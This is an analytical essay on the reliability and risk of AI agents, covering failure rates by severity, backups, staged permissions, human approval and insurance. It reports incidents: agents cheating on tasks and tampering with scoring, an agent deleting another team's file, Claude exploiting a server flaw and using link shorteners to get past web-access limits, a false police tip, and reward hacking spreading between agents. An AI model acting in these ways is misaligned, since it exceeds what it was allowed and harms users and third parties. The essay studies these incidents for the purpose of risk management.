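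An office that has the agent take 100 actions a day would see two slips a day, a wrong message every 20 days and destroyed data once every 10,000 days, so its staff would judge the agent almost entirely by the slips. In Yang and colleagues' memory test, one visible failure lowered trust about as much as two or three successes raised it. If people react to software agents in the same way, a developer who relies on complaints and satisfaction scores will work mainly on reducing slips. That may be good for business, since annoyed customers leave, but it removes very little of the harm.

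The ranking depends on the chance of destroying data, which is the least certain number in the table. If the true chance were 1 in 20 million, that failure would cost an average of 10 cents per action, the same as the slips. By the rule of three, the company would need 60 million actions without such a loss to show the chance is that low.

### Measuring how often and how badly agents fail

Developers usually report the share of tasks an agent completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring four other properties: consistency (whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task), robustness (how it copes when conditions change), predictability (whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail), and safety (how severe the consequences are when it fails). It argues that a more capable agent is not necessarily more reliable, so reliability needs its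 own tests.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats safety as dependent on both the frequency of violations and their consequences. It also describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. This makes average harm very hard to estimate from a sample. In the example, the average failure costs about $115, but a tester who examined 1,000 failures would have a 95% chance of seeing no cases of destroyed data, and would then estimate the average at about $17.

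The same work recommends judging everything an agent does during a task, because the final result can hide a dangerous step. An agent that deletes a database, notices the mistake and restores the data may still give the right answer. For agents that act on outside systems, the work also recommends testing whether people can recover from a failure.

Few published measurements cover both frequency and severity. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with each variant repeated five times. The table adds results for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*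 (2026).

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These frequencies don't measure severity. "Cheating" covers both tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A company would want to count these two kinds of cheating separately.

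Without a severity scale, small differences in the ranking mean little. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated about a fifth as often as Claude Fable 5.2, so it would do more total harm if its average cheat were more than five times as severe as Fable's. Comparing the extremes is safer, because Astra's average cheat would have to be almost 80 times as severe as Gemini 3.8 Flash's for Astra to do more total harm.

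How often a model misbehaves can still be a warning about how serious its misbehavior could be. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the results and makes this argument in its title, and there is some evidence for it. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But nobody can use a cheating rate of 4.1% to calculate how often a model will destroy a customer's data. Twenty-five scenarios are also very few. Even an agent that cheated in none of them could cheat in up to one scenario in nine, at 95% confidence, and that assumes the scenarios are a random sample of its future work.

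Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

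Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or in what share of runs the behaviour appeared. Readers can therefore tell roughly how bad the failures were but can't estimate how often to expect one. Anthropic was also still searching. It had looked first for cases as severe as the earlier incidents, found none, and then moved on to milder ones.

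One of the milder cases shows how hard it is to grade severity. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. A developer who grades failures by outcome alone will put cases like this in the lowest class, even though this one could credibly have led detectives to spend weeks on a false lead or question an innocent person.

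Users' own reports do come with grades. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints about AI agents from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong. An AI model sorted them by harm:

| Harm | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Negligible (no real damage) | 40.7% |
| Minor (recoverable loss) | 38.1% |
| Significant (real cost to recover) | 17.1% |
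| Severe (irreversible or critical) | 3.4% |

According to the site, nobody has verified the reports. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because there is no count of successful tasks. The true share of severe failures is probably far below 3.4%, because people rarely post publicly about minor ones. The scale is still useful because it grades failures mainly by whether someone can undo them.

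A better report would give a rate for each class of harm and the number of actions used to calculate it. After 100,000 actions, the agent in the example would have made about 2,000 slips and sent about 50 wrong messages, and it would probably have destroyed no data. In that case, the report should give the rate of data destruction as "below 3 in 100,000", since zero would suggest that the failure can't happen. Developers would still choose the classes and assign failures to them, so outsiders would need to check a sample.

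Such reports would probably help companies and insurers more than the general public. Korean respondents in Liu and colleagues' study reacted weakly even to tenfold changes in a death rate, and there is no reason to expect people to read a table of software failures more closely.

### Limiting what an agent can destroy

After 100,000 actions without a data loss, the company can't rule out a rate of 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the assumed rate. At $2 million per loss, that rate would cost an average of $60 per action. With backups that limit each loss to $20,000, it would cost 60 cents. Backups therefore reduce the harm even if the company is badly wrong about how often the agent fails. To know whether an improvement in the agent's accuracy had also reduced the harm, the company would have to measure a very rare event.

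Backups may also raise acceptance more than a lower failure rate would, if managers are as insensitive to the probability of losing data as Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants were to the probability of an electric shock. But managers who work with budgets may be much more sensitive to probability.

Backups fail when the agent can reach them. Suppose that one time in ten, whatever leads the agent to destroy the data also leads it to destroy the backup. The expected loss from this failure is then

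1/1,000,000 × (0.9 × $20,000 + 0.1 × $2,000,000) = $0.22

instead of 2 cents. The backups still save $1.78 per action, but nine-tenths of the remaining loss comes from cases where both copies are gone. Keeping a copy that the agent has no permission to change is worth more at that point than making backups more often.

Written instructions are a weak substitute for permissions. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour it found as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted by Fortune). An agent that works around a website's fee might also work around an instruction to leave a folder alone.

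Some harm can't be undone. A company can restore a database, but it can't recall a leaked customer list or a message someone has already read. It can delay actions that risk such harm, for example by holding outgoing messages for ten minutes, or limit their size by capping how much an agent may pay or how many people it may write to in an hour. Each limit also makes the agent less useful. If a cap prevents 10 cents of expected loss per action but costs 50 cents in employee time, the company is better off without it.

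### Widening permissions in stages

A company could start an agent with permissions that let it do little damage and extend them as it completes more actions without a serious failure. After n such actions, the rule of three puts the rate of serious failures below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. As a rough schedule, the company could therefore limit the largest loss the agent can cause to n/3 dollars, which would keep the expected loss from serious failures under about $1 per action.

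| Actions without a serious failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Largest loss to allow | Time at 1,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | 3 days |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $20,000 | 2 months |
| 6 million | 1 in 2 million | $2 million | 16 years |

The company could let the agent work on production data after two months if backups limit the loss to $20,000, but would have to wait 16 years without them. By then it would have replaced the agent many times over. For the most severe failures, this kind of schedule is practical only when combined with limits on the damage.

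A clean record under tight permissions may also be weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can't delete anything will never delete the wrong thing, however often it tries. The company should log the actions that the agent's permissions blocked and count a blocked attempt to delete live data as a failure.

A change in an agent's surroundings can also invalidate its record. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. A company that tests an agent alone and then deploys it in a team in effect has no record of how it behaves there.

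Anthropic's response in October worked like such a schedule in reverse, withdrawing live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch this kind of behaviour. According to Rijo, the company says the tools blocked every case in its report. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. A harder test would use workarounds that nobody had seen when the tools were built.

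People may not follow a schedule for widening an agent's permissions. Experienced Claude Code users relied on automatic approval more often than new ones did. If the company lets its staff decide when to widen permissions, they will probably do so based on how well the routine work is going.

### Where human approval helps

Suppose one action in 1,000 is a command that could delete production data, and only those commands risk destroying data. Each one then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $2 million loss, an expected loss of $2,000. A careful review costs $20 of an engineer's time and catches half of the dangerous commands.

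| What the engineer reviews, per 1,000 actions | Cost of review | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Only the command that could delete data | $20 | $1,000 |
| All 1,000 actions | $20,000 | $1,175 |

Reviewing everything takes 1,000 times as much work and prevents only slightly more harm. It would probably prevent less harm than the table shows, because people who approve hundreds of harmless requests pay less attention to each one.

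Approval and backups partly replace each other. Once backups limit the loss to $20,000, the expected loss from a risky command falls to $20. A review that costs $20 and catches half of the dangerous commands then saves only $10 on average. The company should keep its reviewers for actions it can't undo, such as large payments or messages to thousands of customers.

This approach has two weaknesses. The company has to know in advance which actions are dangerous, and most lists would not include running commands through a flaw in someone else's server, as Claude did. Reviewers also have to recognize danger, and giving them few requests may not be enough for that, since about five in six of Anthropic's hired testers approved a clearly dangerous command even early in a session. An experiment in which people review one or two requests a day on systems they are responsible for would give a much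 better estimate of the catch rate, which could be well above or below the half assumed here.

### When one fault reaches every user

The example covers only one company's agent. In practice, thousands of companies may use the same model, and a fault in it can affect all of them on the same day. Such a correlated failure could come from a faulty update or from a malicious instruction on a popular website that every copy of the agent reads and follows.

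Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $2 million loss in any year. The insurer expects ten losses a year, totaling $20 million, and could cover them by charging each company $2,000 plus a share of operating expenses.

| | Losses are independent | One fault hits everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $20 million |
| Typical year | 7 to 13 losses, $14–26 million | No losses |
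| Chance of losses above $40 million | About 1 in 600 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss in the worst credible year | Perhaps $50 million | $20 billion |

If losses are independent, an insurer with $40 million available can almost always pay. If one fault causes all of them, covering them would take 1,000 years of premiums. Real portfolios would fall between these extremes because customers use different models and give them different permissions.

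Insurers often handle correlated losses by capping payouts for a single event, passing part of the risk to reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), or excluding the risk, as ordinary home policies exclude war and nuclear accidents. They have the same reasons to do so with AI agents. A company might then have a policy that covers wrong messages but does not fully cover the failure that makes up most of its expected loss. Insurers would also want to know which model each customer uses, regardless of how careful that customer is.

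Agents can also pass a fault to one another. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Catching a cheat did little to stop it from spreading. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Agents also cheated again on new problems, at a rate of 70% if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% if they had seen an empty record.

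These experiments and the break-in at Hugging Face, which about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined, are strong reasons to doubt any calculation that treats agents in a team as independent. If each of ten agents has a 1 in 100 chance of missing an error, the chance that all ten miss it is negligible when they work independently, but 1 in 100 when nine of them copy the first. The experiments concerned agents that cheated to pass automatic checks, however, so they don't show that destructive actions spread in the same way.

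A company can reduce its exposure by installing updates on a few machines first and by removing bad examples from the records its agents share, rather than just labelling them as rejected. Using models from several developers may also help, though separately built systems can still have the same faults.

### Raising acceptance without lowering risk

Developers can also try to increase acceptance directly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to forecast high school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test. Participants could use a statistical model, after learning that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to take its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

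How much control people had over the model's forecasts hardly mattered, as long as they had some. In a second study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles could barely reduce the model's average error of 17.5, yet allowing it raised acceptance by 21 points.

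People who could adjust the model in the first round were also more willing to use it unchanged in the next (30% against 12%). The effect isn't specific to machines, however. In a supplementary experiment, the option to make small adjustments raised the share of people who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, about as much as it did for the algorithm.

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. According to the paper, the most promising approaches include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

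Neither of those makes the algorithm safer, but either can still help users if the algorithm is better than the alternative and people reject it by mistake. In the last study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who chose to rely on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, while those who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9. Participants chose their own groups, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in them. Still, people who used the model because they had gained a little control almost certainly made better forecasts and earned more. The worst outcome was a lost bonus, and nobody else could be hurt.

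The same technique could mislead people who use agents. A confirmation button may make them comfortable with an agent, just as a 2-percentile adjustment made people comfortable with a forecast. If users approve nearly everything, the button prevents little harm, yet they may believe that they are in control. The button can also leave them with the blame. Awad and colleagues' participants blamed a human driver who failed to step in more than a machine that failed to step in, and they would probably also blame an employee who clicked "approve" before an agent deleted the database.

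An agent's popularity can mislead even when the usage figures are accurate. Suppose 10,000 people have each given the agent in the example 100 actions, for a total of one million. There is a 37% chance that none of them has lost any data. Even if one has, the developer can accurately advertise that 99.99% of users have never had a serious problem. The users' experience is good evidence of how often the agent makes slips or sends wrong messages, but it reveals almost nothing about how often the agent loses data, the failure that accounts for 85% of the expected loss.

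To tell the two cases apart, one can ask whether a user would still accept the agent after reading its failure rates by class of harm and a realistic estimate of how many dangerous actions the approval step catches. If so, the added control or reassurance has helped that person overcome a mistaken fear. If the developer would rather the user didn't read those figures, the acceptance rests on a false belief, much as it did in Taebi's example of the Louisiana communities that applied for a "chemical facility".

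An agent can also harm people other than the user who agreed to its use. Claude's unintended actions affected the websites of a police department, a university and several government agencies, none of which had chosen to use it. Good backups protect a company's own records, but they don't help the people who run those websites.
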